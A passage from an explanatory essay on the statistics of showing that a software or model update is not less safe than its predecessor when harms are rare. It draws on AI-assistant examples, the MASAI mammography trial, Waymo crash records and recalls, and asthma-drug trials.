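To compare the versions directly, the developer counts harms from both. Suppose that they have equal exposure and the same true harm rate, so that each is expected to cause $h$ harms. The usual approximation gives the logarithm of the estimated rate ratio a standard error of

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{h} + \frac{1}{h}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{h}}.$$

With a margin of $M$, the candidate passes if the estimate plus $z_a s$ is below $\ln M$. For a false-positive rate of 2.5%, $z_a$ is 1.96. Because the versions are equally safe, the estimated logarithm varies around zero, and it comes out below $z_b s$ in 80% of tests if $z_b$ is 0.84. The test therefore has 80% power when $z_a s + z_b s = \ln M$, and solving for $h$ gives

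$$h = \frac{2(z_a + z_b)^2}{(\ln M)^2}.$$

For a margin of 1.5 the numerator is 15.7 and the denominator is 0.164, so each version has to cause about 96 harms. Dividing by the harm rate converts this to conversations:

| Margin | Expected harms per version | Conversations per version at 1 harm in 100,000 | Conversations per version at 1 harm in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 3.3 million | 330 million |
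| 1.5 | 96 | 9.6 million | 960 million |
| 1.2 | 472 | 47 million | 4.7 billion |
| 1.05 | 6,595 | 660 million | 66 billion |

If an assistant has a million conversations a day, split evenly between the two versions, the 1.5 test would take 19 days for the more common harm. For the rarer harm, it would take more than five years, and both versions would be obsolete long before it finished.

The required number of harms depends only on the margin and the error rates. If the harm is rarer, the same 96 events take longer to accumulate. The requirement is inversely proportional to the square of the margin's logarithm, so when the margin is close to 1, halving the permitted increase roughly quadruples the number of harms needed. The last row uses the margin that came from capping extra harms at 5,000 over ten billion conversations. A developer with that much traffic could run the test in about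 1.3 billion conversations, or 13% of the total, but it would have to count about 13,000 harms before it had an answer.

If the candidate is as safe as the predecessor, the 96 harms in its half of the test would have happened anyway. If it is twice as dangerous, running the test to its planned end harms about 96 more people. When the harms are serious, that is a reason to look for other evidence first and to stop the test early if the candidate looks bad.

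### What changes the requirement

Half of the variance in the formula comes from uncertainty about the predecessor's harm rate. If the developer knows that rate precisely, one of the two $1/h$ terms disappears and the requirement falls to about 48 harms from the candidate, or 4.8 million conversations. An exact Poisson calculation reduces this to about 4 million. The 3.17 million in the first table is lower still because it allows a 5% error rate. The developer can get a precise rate from the predecessor's old records only if the rate has not changed since.

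A developer can get most of the same reduction by running both versions at once with unequal shares of traffic. If the candidate handles 5% of conversations, it needs about 5 million, while the predecessor handles 95 million. That is five times the total traffic of an even split, but the candidate handles only about half as many conversations, so this is usually the better choice for a company with plenty of traffic.

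The candidate's true safety matters even more. If its true rate ratio is $R$, the predecessor's expected number of harms has to be

$$h = \frac{(z_a+z_b)^2\,(1 + 1/R)}{\left(\ln (M/R)\right)^2}.$$

With a margin of 1.5 and equal exposure, this gives:

| True rate ratio | Predecessor's expected harms | Conversations per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 2.0 million |
| 0.8 | 45 | 4.5 million |
| 1 | 96 | 9.6 million |
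| 1.1 | 156 | 15.6 million |
| 1.2 | 289 | 29 million |

If the candidate is truly twice as safe as its predecessor, the developer needs to observe about a fifth as much use as if the two were equally safe, because the candidate is further from the margin. A candidate that is 20% worse is still within the margin, but showing this takes three times as much use as it would for an equally safe one.

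A developer that believes its new model is much safer than the old one may be tempted to plan a test of only 2 million conversations per version. If the developer is right, the test will probably succeed, but if the new model is only as safe as the old one, the chance of passing drops to about 24%. This plan does not endanger users as long as the developer treats a failed test as a failure. However, the developer may dismiss the failure by saying that the test was too small. Planning for a ratio of 1, which assumes the two models are equally safe, avoids that argument.

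Stricter error rates increase the requirement only moderately. For a margin of 1.5, raising the power from 80% to 90% increases it from 96 harms per version to 128. Giving both versions the same recorded inputs can reduce the requirement, because some of the random variation between users then cancels out.

### An exact test for small counts

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which works well for 96 harms but badly for 5. It fails if one version causes no harm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. For small counts, an exact alternative needs only the binomial distribution.

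Suppose that the two versions have equal exposure and cause $T$ harms between them. If the candidate's true rate ratio is exactly at the margin $M$, each harm comes from the candidate with probability $M/(1+M)$, which is 0.6 for a margin of 1.5. If the candidate caused $c$ of the harms, the test calculates how likely a result that good or better would be:

$$P(X \le c) = \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{T}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{\,T-k}.$$

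The candidate passes if this probability is 2.5% or less. The calculation doesn't depend on the underlying harm rate, so the developer doesn't need to know it. If the candidate and predecessor have different numbers of conversations, $t_C$ and $t_P$ respectively, the share changes from $M/(1+M)$ to $Mt_C/(Mt_C+t_P)$.

With no harms from the candidate, the formula reduces to $0.4^T$. That is 2.56% for four predecessor harms, which is why even a harm-free candidate just failed in the earlier example, and 1.02% for five, which passes. The smallest predecessor counts that let a candidate pass are:

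| Candidate's harms | Predecessor's harms needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 |

With counts this small, the candidate's observed harm rate must be no more than half the predecessor's to show that the candidate is not 50% worse. The requirement is looser when the counts are larger. If the predecessor caused 96 harms, the candidate could cause up to 108 and still pass, even though its estimated harm rate would be 12.5% higher.

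The exact test's false-positive rate is usually below 2.5% because counts are whole numbers. With five harms in total, for instance, the rate is 1%, and with four or fewer, no result passes. This also reduces the test's power, which is slightly below the formula's 80% at an expected 96 harms per version.

### When harms come in clusters

The exact test gives exact results only if the harms are independent. Suppose that a software fault makes the assistant misread dosage tables for one afternoon and 30 people receive dangerous advice. To predict next month's harm, the developer needs to know how often such faults occur, and the 30 harms are evidence of only one fault.

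One heavy user can have the same effect. Say the predecessor causes 96 harms, of which 77 are isolated and 19 come from one person who keeps returning to the same dangerous subject. A rough measure of the effective number of independent harms is the square of the total divided by the sum of the squared cluster sizes:

$$\frac{96^2}{77 \times 1^2 + 19^2} = \frac{9{,}216}{438} \approx 21.$$

So when one user accounts for a fifth of the harms, more than three-quarters of the information is lost. If the candidate's harms cluster in the same way, a test designed for a margin of 1.5 would have 80% power only for a margin of about 2.4.

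When prompts or conversations come in groups of equal size, survey statisticians use the *design effect*, $1 + (g-1)\rho$, where $g$ is the group size and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. Dividing the number of prompts or conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In Kaur's example, prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size of a thousand prompts is about 290.

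Clustering also makes a harm-free result more likely to occur by chance. Suppose the 200,000 harm-free conversations came from 2,000 scenarios with 100 variations each, again with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 10.9, the effective sample is about 18,000, and the rule of three gives a limit of 16 harms per 100,000 instead of 1.5. Kaur cautions that using an effective sample size here is only a first approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own harm rate drawn from a beta distribution. For this example, that model gives a limit of about 6.5 per 100,000, which is lower but still far outside the margin.

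Developers don't always publish enough information for outsiders to make this correction. Kaur examines a result from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, in which testers gave the model 328 harmful prompts and sampled five responses to each. For four prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. But users encounter individual responses, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640. About half the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful, so the total could be anywhere from 5 to 18, depending on the other three.

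A developer can make the counts closer to independent by counting each user or each fault only once, but this changes the claim, because a fault that hurts a thousand people then counts the same as a fault that hurts one. It is better to count every harm and calculate the uncertainty from the variation between users or faults. When a single cause accounts for most of the harms, no correction will make the comparison reliable, and the developer should report that cause separately.

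### A completed trial with a rare outcome

At least one large randomised non-inferiority trial of AI has had a rare harm as its main outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of this trial, the Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast cancer screening. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them.

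The main outcome was *interval cancer*, a cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers set the margin at 20%, so the upper bound on the ratio of the rate with AI support to the rate without it had to be below 1.2. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening met the margin.

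We can check this against the formula using the raw counts. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives group sizes of 53,043 and 52,872. The standard error of the log ratio is $\sqrt{1/82 + 1/93} \approx 0.151$, which gives an interval from 0.65 to 1.18 and matches the published one.

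With two more interval cancers in the AI group, MASAI would have failed, because the upper bound would have been 1.21, above the margin of 1.2. The formula shows that this margin requires about 472 events per group if the two methods are equally good, and the trial had fewer than a fifth of that. With so few events, a trial of two equally good methods would have had only about a one-in-four chance of passing. MASAI passed because the AI group had fewer interval cancers than the control group. The AI method may be better, or luck may have contributed.

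MASAI compared AI-supported screening with standard reading by radiologists, so it is evidence that this use of AI is no worse than established human practice. It did not compare the software with an earlier AI system, so it doesn't show whether the next version will be as good. To test that with the same design, margin and power, a hospital would need about 305,000 women screened with each version if both had an interval cancer rate of 1.55 per 1,000, which is 155 times the assistant's rate. MASAI began recruiting in April 2021, and its last participants had completed two years of follow-up by December 2025.

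## What the driverless-car mileage record could and could not show

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they were safe. Google's fleet had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, almost always with a trained operator at the wheel. By June 2026 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271 million miles with no human driver. This record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure people less often than human drivers do, but much weaker evidence that each new version of the software is as safe as the last.

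### RAND's estimates

Kalra and Paddock used the US figures for 2013 as their human benchmark: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They then calculated how many miles a developer would need to support three different claims with 95% confidence:

| Claim | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries | Miles needed for reported crashes |
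|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles comes from the rule of three. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. (The assistant test also needs 96 harms, but that is a coincidence.) For the 20% improvement, Kalra and Paddock give two distances. A fleet that really was 20% safer would have only a 50% chance of passing the test after 5 billion miles, and an 80% chance after 11 billion. A fleet that was only 5% safer would need 215 billion miles for the same 80% chance.

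A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving before release. Fleets are now much larger, so the estimates in years are out of date, but the mileage figures are still valid.

Even these distances are underestimates, because the calculation treats the human death rate as known and fixed, but it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved. Kalra and Paddock also pointed out that a non-inferiority test might need fewer miles. By the exact calculation used earlier for the assistant, a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would need about 2.9 billion miles, more than ten times Waymo's record, for an 80% chance of showing that its rate was less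 than 50% above theirs.

### What Waymo's cars have shown

Waymo's online safety hub gives crash rates for its driverless cars in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, alongside estimated rates for human drivers on similar streets. The rates and reductions below are Waymo's figures through June 2026. The counts are calculated from those figures, and the intervals are exact Poisson intervals that treat the human rates as known.

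| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

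These reductions are so large that Waymo could show them without driving billions of miles. Human drivers would average 3 serious crashes in 14 million miles, so a fleet that had none in that distance would show a lower rate with 95% confidence. A fleet with 5% of the human rate has an 86% chance of having none. A fleet only 20% safer would need about 580 million miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula, more than twice Waymo's whole record.

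The large human record also reduces uncertainty. Waymo shows that the interval for its airbag comparison hardly changes once the human benchmark covers more than 100 million miles, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from Waymo's own crash count. When two software versions are compared, both counts are small, so both add considerable uncertainty.

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately but includes them in its "serious injury or worse" category. It says it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. By June 2026 the fleet had driven 271 million miles, almost the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock set for a fatality-free demonstration. Human drivers would have caused about 3 deaths over that distance at the 2013 national rate. But a single death would make that demonstration fail, and even a fleet with one-fifth of the human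 death rate would have only a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without one. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets.

Independent researchers have confirmed the general result. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, analyzed the crash reports that driverless-car companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real road crashes, then judged which of the remaining 736 a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% qualified, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

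The results varied widely by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Waymo had only begun limited driving in Austin in 2024, so that estimate is based on little data. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, though injury crashes are a different measure from police-reportable crashes.

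Insurance claims are a third source of data and do not depend on police reports. *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest generation human driven vehicles*, a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, used liability claims to represent crashes in which the driver was at fault. Waymo (2024) reported 9 property damage claims and 2 bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with 78 and 26 expected from human drivers, reductions of 88% and 92%. Because there were only two injury claims, the 95% interval for the reduction in injury claims runs from 72% to 99%.

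### Disputes over the human benchmark

Companies must report driverless crashes that many human drivers would not report to the police. The federal road safety regulator estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human benchmark for crashes with any injury to compensate. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries. If human drivers fail to report some of those, Waymo's figures understate its reductions in them.

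Towing is also a misleading measure of crash severity. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 791 driverless-system crashes in the federal data in which only the automated car was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. The automated car had usually been hit while stationary, so damage alone would not explain this difference. Companies tow cars that can't resume driving on their own, even when the damage is slight. Counting every towed car as a serious crash would therefore partly measure how companies recover their vehicles.

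The comparison also depends on where the cars drive. Waymo's benchmark for human injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, and rates also differ between districts of the same city. Waymo therefore weights the human rates by where its cars drive. It can't do the same for time of day, because the available figures for human mileage are annual averages. Crashes are more common late at night, so this could bias the comparison in either direction, depending on whether Waymo's cars do more or less of their driving at night than people do. None of the cities gets much snow, so the record can't show how safely the cars drive in it.

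Another dispute is about which human drivers to compare Waymo with. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, points out that the average human driver includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety features. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the existing level of safety, and that nobody has reliable local mileage figures for sober drivers alone. The Swiss Re study partly addresses the point about old cars by comparing Waymo with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

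A rough calculation suggests that drunk driving can't explain the difference either. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes. Removing the same share of serious crashes from the human benchmark, but keeping all the miles drunk drivers drove, would reduce the expected number from 58 to about 34. Waymo's three serious crashes would still be 91% below that.

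A subtler problem is that driverless cars often have no one inside who could be hurt, whereas human-driven cars always have a driver. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. In crashes serious enough to compare with police-reported ones, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless cases and 66% of the human ones. Among occupied driverless cars the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is inside, fell by about as much as injuries. That is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain the whole benefit, but occupancy could still distort a comparison between software versions. If the cars carried passengers more often after an update, injuries per mile could rise even though the driving had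 not changed.

Finally, Waymo leaves freeways out of the published comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, so the comparison offers no evidence about whether its cars are safer than human drivers there. The other disputes could change the estimated reductions by several percentage points, but none is large enough to make Waymo's cars look as dangerous as human drivers on city streets.

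### Comparing one software version with the next

Waymo's totals combine every software version it has used without a human driver. The company says that splitting the miles into smaller groups would reduce statistical power, and that safety researchers often combine versions, and even manufacturers, when they study technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Combining versions works well for testing whether a technology prevents crashes, but the average can hide a bad version.

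Suppose a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes and drove 16 million miles in the four weeks before Waymo replaced it. (This assumes 4 million miles a week. Waymo says only that it drives "millions".) The release would cause about 11 extra injury crashes, and the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 81%. If it also doubled the rate of serious crashes, it would still have a 70% chance of causing no serious crashes.

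A direct comparison would take far more driving than Waymo can do. Three serious crashes in 271 million miles is about one per 90 million. At that rate, by the sample-size formula from the previous section, each version would have to drive about 8.6 billion miles to show with 80% power that the new one is within a margin of 1.5, assuming the two are equally safe. At 4 million miles a week, that is 41 years of driving for each version, or 83 years for a fleet that splits its miles between them. The estimate is rough because it is based on only three crashes. Across the 95% interval for the crash rate, the requirement ranges from 3 billion to 42 billion miles per version.

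For crashes with any injury, each version would have to drive about 143 million miles, or 16 months for the divided fleet. This is possible, but Waymo changes its software faster. It deployed one release broadly in mid-September 2025 and had replaced it by mid-November.

The comparison is this hard because the cars have so few serious crashes. If Waymo's cars had them as often as human drivers do, about nineteen times their actual rate, the same test would take about 450 million miles per version.

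Even if a new version doubled the rate of serious crashes, that rate would still be 90% below the human rate. A new version could show that it was better than human drivers in 14 million miles, or three and a half weeks, if it had no serious crashes in that time. That may be enough for a regulator deciding whether to allow driverless taxis at all. But a company that promised only to beat human drivers could keep its promise even if its cars became almost nineteen times as dangerous.

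Waymo's figures allow a rough comparison between earlier and later software. In an example explaining its statistics, the company gives an earlier count of 34 crashes with an airbag deployment over 71.1 million miles. The full record has about 80 such crashes over 271.3 million miles, which leaves about 46 in the later 200.2 million miles. The rate therefore fell from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles, so the later rate was 0.48 times the earlier one (95% interval 0.31 to 0.75).

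The human benchmark barely changed, at 1.65 per million miles for the earlier stage and 1.61 for the full record, so easier streets probably don't explain the improvement. Changes in Waymo's methods might explain some of it. The later software as a whole was probably safer on this measure, and the upper bound is comfortably below a margin of 1.5. But both periods include many releases, so this isn't evidence that each release was at least as safe as the one before.

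Waymo says that it decides whether a release is safe enough by testing every candidate against acceptance criteria and by making a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It uses the crash record to check that process after deployment, and does not claim that the record settles whether a release is safe enough.

### When an update or a new setting brings a new defect

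Koopman's most important objection is that software updates can create new defects. When Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated that it would need about 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average human driver. That estimate assumed that updates never create new defects, which Koopman called "not how things work in the real world". The fleet has since grown so much that the 20-year timetable is obsolete, but the objection still applies. If an update can change how dangerous the cars are, the miles driven before it are only indirect evidence of how dangerous they are after it.

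Waymo's August 2025 software release, for example, changed how its cars predict what other road users will do, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, the software sometimes wrongly classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo reported that this behaviour appeared only with the August release.

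The first known case that Waymo identified was from 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped school buses and found the cause. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 citations but had no collisions, so a comparison based on injuries or airbag deployments would have found no extra harm from this defect. Waymo found the problem because it was also tracking how often its cars passed stopped school buses.

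Fixing the defect again raised the question of whether the new version was better than the one it replaced. Waymo believed that its update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district recorded five more incidents that November after Waymo said it had updated the software. A year later, the federal regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations had come after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The period after the fix was also much longer, so the count alone doesn't show whether the rate fell. To tell, investigators would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered before and after the fix.

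Freeways posed a different problem because the main record did not cover them. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

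Similar incidents happened again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where construction crews were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). It also told KQED that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action in response to those in May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026).

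Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed two recalls on 19 November, which appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a fix at the end of the month. The other, which came after a collision, was for failing to follow hand signals from police and emergency workers at intersections. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

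Waymo's crash comparison could not have revealed the freeway problem in advance. It covers only city streets, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. Even if Waymo had included freeways, and each of the seven cars on 18 May had seriously injured someone, the total would have risen from 3 serious crashes to 10, which would still have been an 83% reduction compared with human drivers.

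The incidents do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, and neither the regulators nor the company has given a rate for comparison. Even without one, the department had enough reason to restrict the cars until Waymo could show that it had corrected the problem, because the same dangerous behaviour had returned after an attempted fix.

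The best reply to Koopman is that the crash record tests Waymo's process for approving releases. If that process has repeatedly approved safe software, there is some reason to expect the next release to be safe. Waymo makes this argument when it says that good results after deployment build confidence in its safety framework. The school bus case partly supports this argument, because Waymo found a bad update and began replacing it within two months, before anyone was hurt.

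Evidence about a release process grows with the number of releases, and extra miles on the same release add little. If 50 comparable releases had all been safe, up to 6% of future ones could still be dangerous by the rule of three. Those 50 would also have to resemble the next release, which is hard to assume if the next one involves a new kind of road or a major software change. Using Waymo's record this way requires knowing how many releases it covers and how each one performed, which the combined crash rates don't show.

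## Using more frequent outcomes in place of the rare harm

Waymo found its school bus defect without waiting for a crash, by tracking how often its cars passed stopped buses. A *surrogate outcome* is a more frequent event measured in place of a rare harm, and it can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the assistant states a wrong dose in 1 in 1,000 conversations, and 1 in 100 of those errors leads to serious harm. A margin of 1.5 requires about 96 events per version, so a test needs about 96,000 conversations per version if it counts wrong doses, and about 9.6 million if it counts serious harms.

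### What makes a surrogate valid

In this example the harm rate is the rate of wrong doses multiplied by the share of them that lead to harm. The ratio between the two versions is therefore also a product:

$$R_{\text{harm}} = R_{\text{wrong doses}} \times R_{\text{harm per wrong dose}}.$$

Counting wrong doses measures only how their number has changed. A candidate might halve them to 50 per 100,000, but the remaining errors might be larger and more convincing, so that 4 in 100 lead to harm, a rate of 2 per 100,000 overall. The developer would then report a 50% improvement even though serious harm had doubled. This is a realistic danger because the errors easiest to remove in training may be the obvious ones that users would have noticed anyway.

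A strong correlation in the predecessor's records does not protect against this. Wrong doses may have come before every recorded harm, and that could be just as true of the candidate. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out stricter criteria for surrogates in medical trials. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the true outcome, and the surrogate must predict the true outcome. The most demanding criterion is that the treatment affects the true outcome only through the surrogate. For an update, that means

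$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{surrogate, version}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{surrogate}).$$

The candidate above fails this criterion because its wrong doses are four times as likely to hurt someone. A candidate would also fail if it caused harm in another way, such as by telling people to stop taking a medicine they need.

Checking that the harm per wrong dose has not risen by 50% would take about 96 harms from each version, as many as testing the harm rate directly. The case for a surrogate must therefore rest on knowledge of how the harm comes about, or on earlier updates in which the surrogate and the harm changed together. Choosing a surrogate close to the harm also helps. If the developer counted only doses high enough to be toxic, and 1 in 10 of those led to harm, the test would need 960,000 conversations per version, but the link between the surrogate and the harm would have less room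 to change.

Surrogate outcomes are more useful for stopping a release than for approving one. If wrong doses double, the developer has good reason to hold the candidate back until it can show the errors have become less dangerous. Even if wrong doses halve, the developer still has to rule out the possibility that the remaining errors are of a more dangerous kind.

### Minor crashes, near misses and disengagements

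Minor crashes are an imperfect surrogate for fatal ones because the share of crashes that are serious varies between drivers. In Waymo's record, about 2% of injury crashes were serious, compared with about 6% in its human benchmark. The Waymo figure is based on only three serious crashes, but it suggests that the reduction in injury crashes understates the reduction in serious ones. An update could have the opposite effect if, for example, the car learned to avoid scrapes in car parks but drove faster on open roads, and so had fewer but more severe crashes.

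Near misses are even more common. Traffic engineers call them *traffic conflicts* and often measure them by time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. They estimate crashes from conflicts using *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. They treat a crash as a conflict in which the time reached zero, fit a curve to the closest conflicts, and extend it to zero. As a simplified example, suppose a fleet has 10,000 conflicts that come within two seconds of a collision and 1,000 that come within one second. If the number falls tenfold again between one second and zero, we should expect about 100 crashes.

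Near misses can be used to predict crashes only if crashes are more extreme versions of the same events. That is plausible for a car that follows others too closely. But a car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't brake at all, and its close calls in traffic are little help in estimating how often that happens. An update that made the car follow at a safer distance but detect fewer pedestrians would reduce the predicted number of crashes while increasing deaths.

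*Disengagements*, in which a test driver takes over from the automated system or the system hands back control, are also much more common than serious accidents. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) describe in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* how they used 51 months of Waymo's reports to forecast future disengagements. They consider such forecasts useful for planning road tests but argue against basing safety claims on them.

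One of their reasons is that disengagements depend on the driver as well as the car. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily, and sometimes miss a danger that passes without consequence. As the car improves, they may also pay less attention or trust it too much. Suppose the old version gets into 100 dangerous situations and drivers take over in 90, while over the same distance the new version gets into 70 and drivers take over in 50. Disengagements have fallen by 44%, but dangerous situations in which nobody intervened have doubled from 10 to 20. A company judged by its disengagements also has an incentive to reduce them without making the car safer.

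Zhao and colleagues' objection to extrapolating from trends matters even more for updates. Disengagements can fall for years even if some updates made the car worse. If the latest update breaks the trend, a forecast based on earlier versions won't reflect this until new failures occur, and with rare harms that may be too late. They would accept extrapolation if there were sound evidence that every update made the car safer, but that is what the developer is trying to show.

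### Asthma drugs and composite outcomes

Drug regulators often deal with rare deaths by using a *composite outcome*, which counts several kinds of event together. In one trial of salmeterol, a drug that relaxes the airways, 13 patients on the drug died of asthma, compared with 3 on placebo. About half of the patients were not taking inhaled steroids, which treat the underlying inflammation, so it was unclear whether salmeterol was also dangerous when taken with them. The FDA required manufacturers of this type of drug to run safety trials of the combination. Because asthma deaths are rare, the trials counted deaths, intubations (insertion of a breathing tube) and hospital admissions together. For adults and adolescents, the margin was a hazard ratio of 2.0.

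One of these trials, AUSTRI, compared salmeterol plus a steroid with the steroid alone in 11,679 patients over 26 weeks. A serious asthma event occurred in 34 patients on the combination and 33 on the steroid alone. The hazard ratio was 1.03, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.66, so the combination passed. But all 67 patients went into hospital, only two needed a breathing tube, and none died of asthma.

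Pooling the three trials in adults and adolescents did not help much. FDA (2017) gives the number of patients with each type of event:

| Outcome | Combination (17,537 patients) | Steroid alone (17,552 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Any serious asthma event | 116 | 105 |
| Hospital admission | 115 | 105 |
| Intubation | 1 | 2 |
| Death from asthma | 2 | 0 |

The pooled hazard ratio for any serious event was 1.10 (interval 0.85 to 1.44). For deaths alone, an exact 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.19 to infinity, so the trials could not rule out even the fourfold increase seen in the earlier trial. If the treatments were equally safe and patients died at the pooled rate, a trial would need about 580,000 patients per group to show that the combination less than doubled the risk of death.

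The same trials show why a milder event can be a poor guide to a more serious one. In total, 1,727 patients on the combination had an asthma attack that needed systemic steroids, compared with 2,009 on the steroid alone, a 14% reduction. Yet 10% more patients on the combination had a serious event. That increase could easily be due to chance, but anyone using attacks as a surrogate would have expected serious events to fall.

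The FDA removed its most prominent warning about asthma deaths from the combination drugs, but noted that the trials were not designed to show no increase in risk. The decision is reasonable if fatal attacks arise in the same way as those that put people in hospital. But AUSTRI excluded patients with a history of life-threatening asthma, who were presumably the most likely to die. The BMJ quotes Fernando Martinez, who wrote an editorial on the trial, as saying that the trial's conclusion may not apply to the most severe and unstable disease.

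### Reusing a trial of earlier models

Developers usually compare versions of an AI model that helps doctors make decisions by accuracy, which is a surrogate for patient outcomes. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) shows how to use a randomised trial of earlier models to bound patients' average outcome under an updated model. The method first determines what the updated model would have recommended for each patient in the trial. If a tested model made the same recommendation for similar patients, those patients' outcomes are evidence about the updated model. If none did, the lower bound uses the worst possible outcome and the upper bound uses the best.

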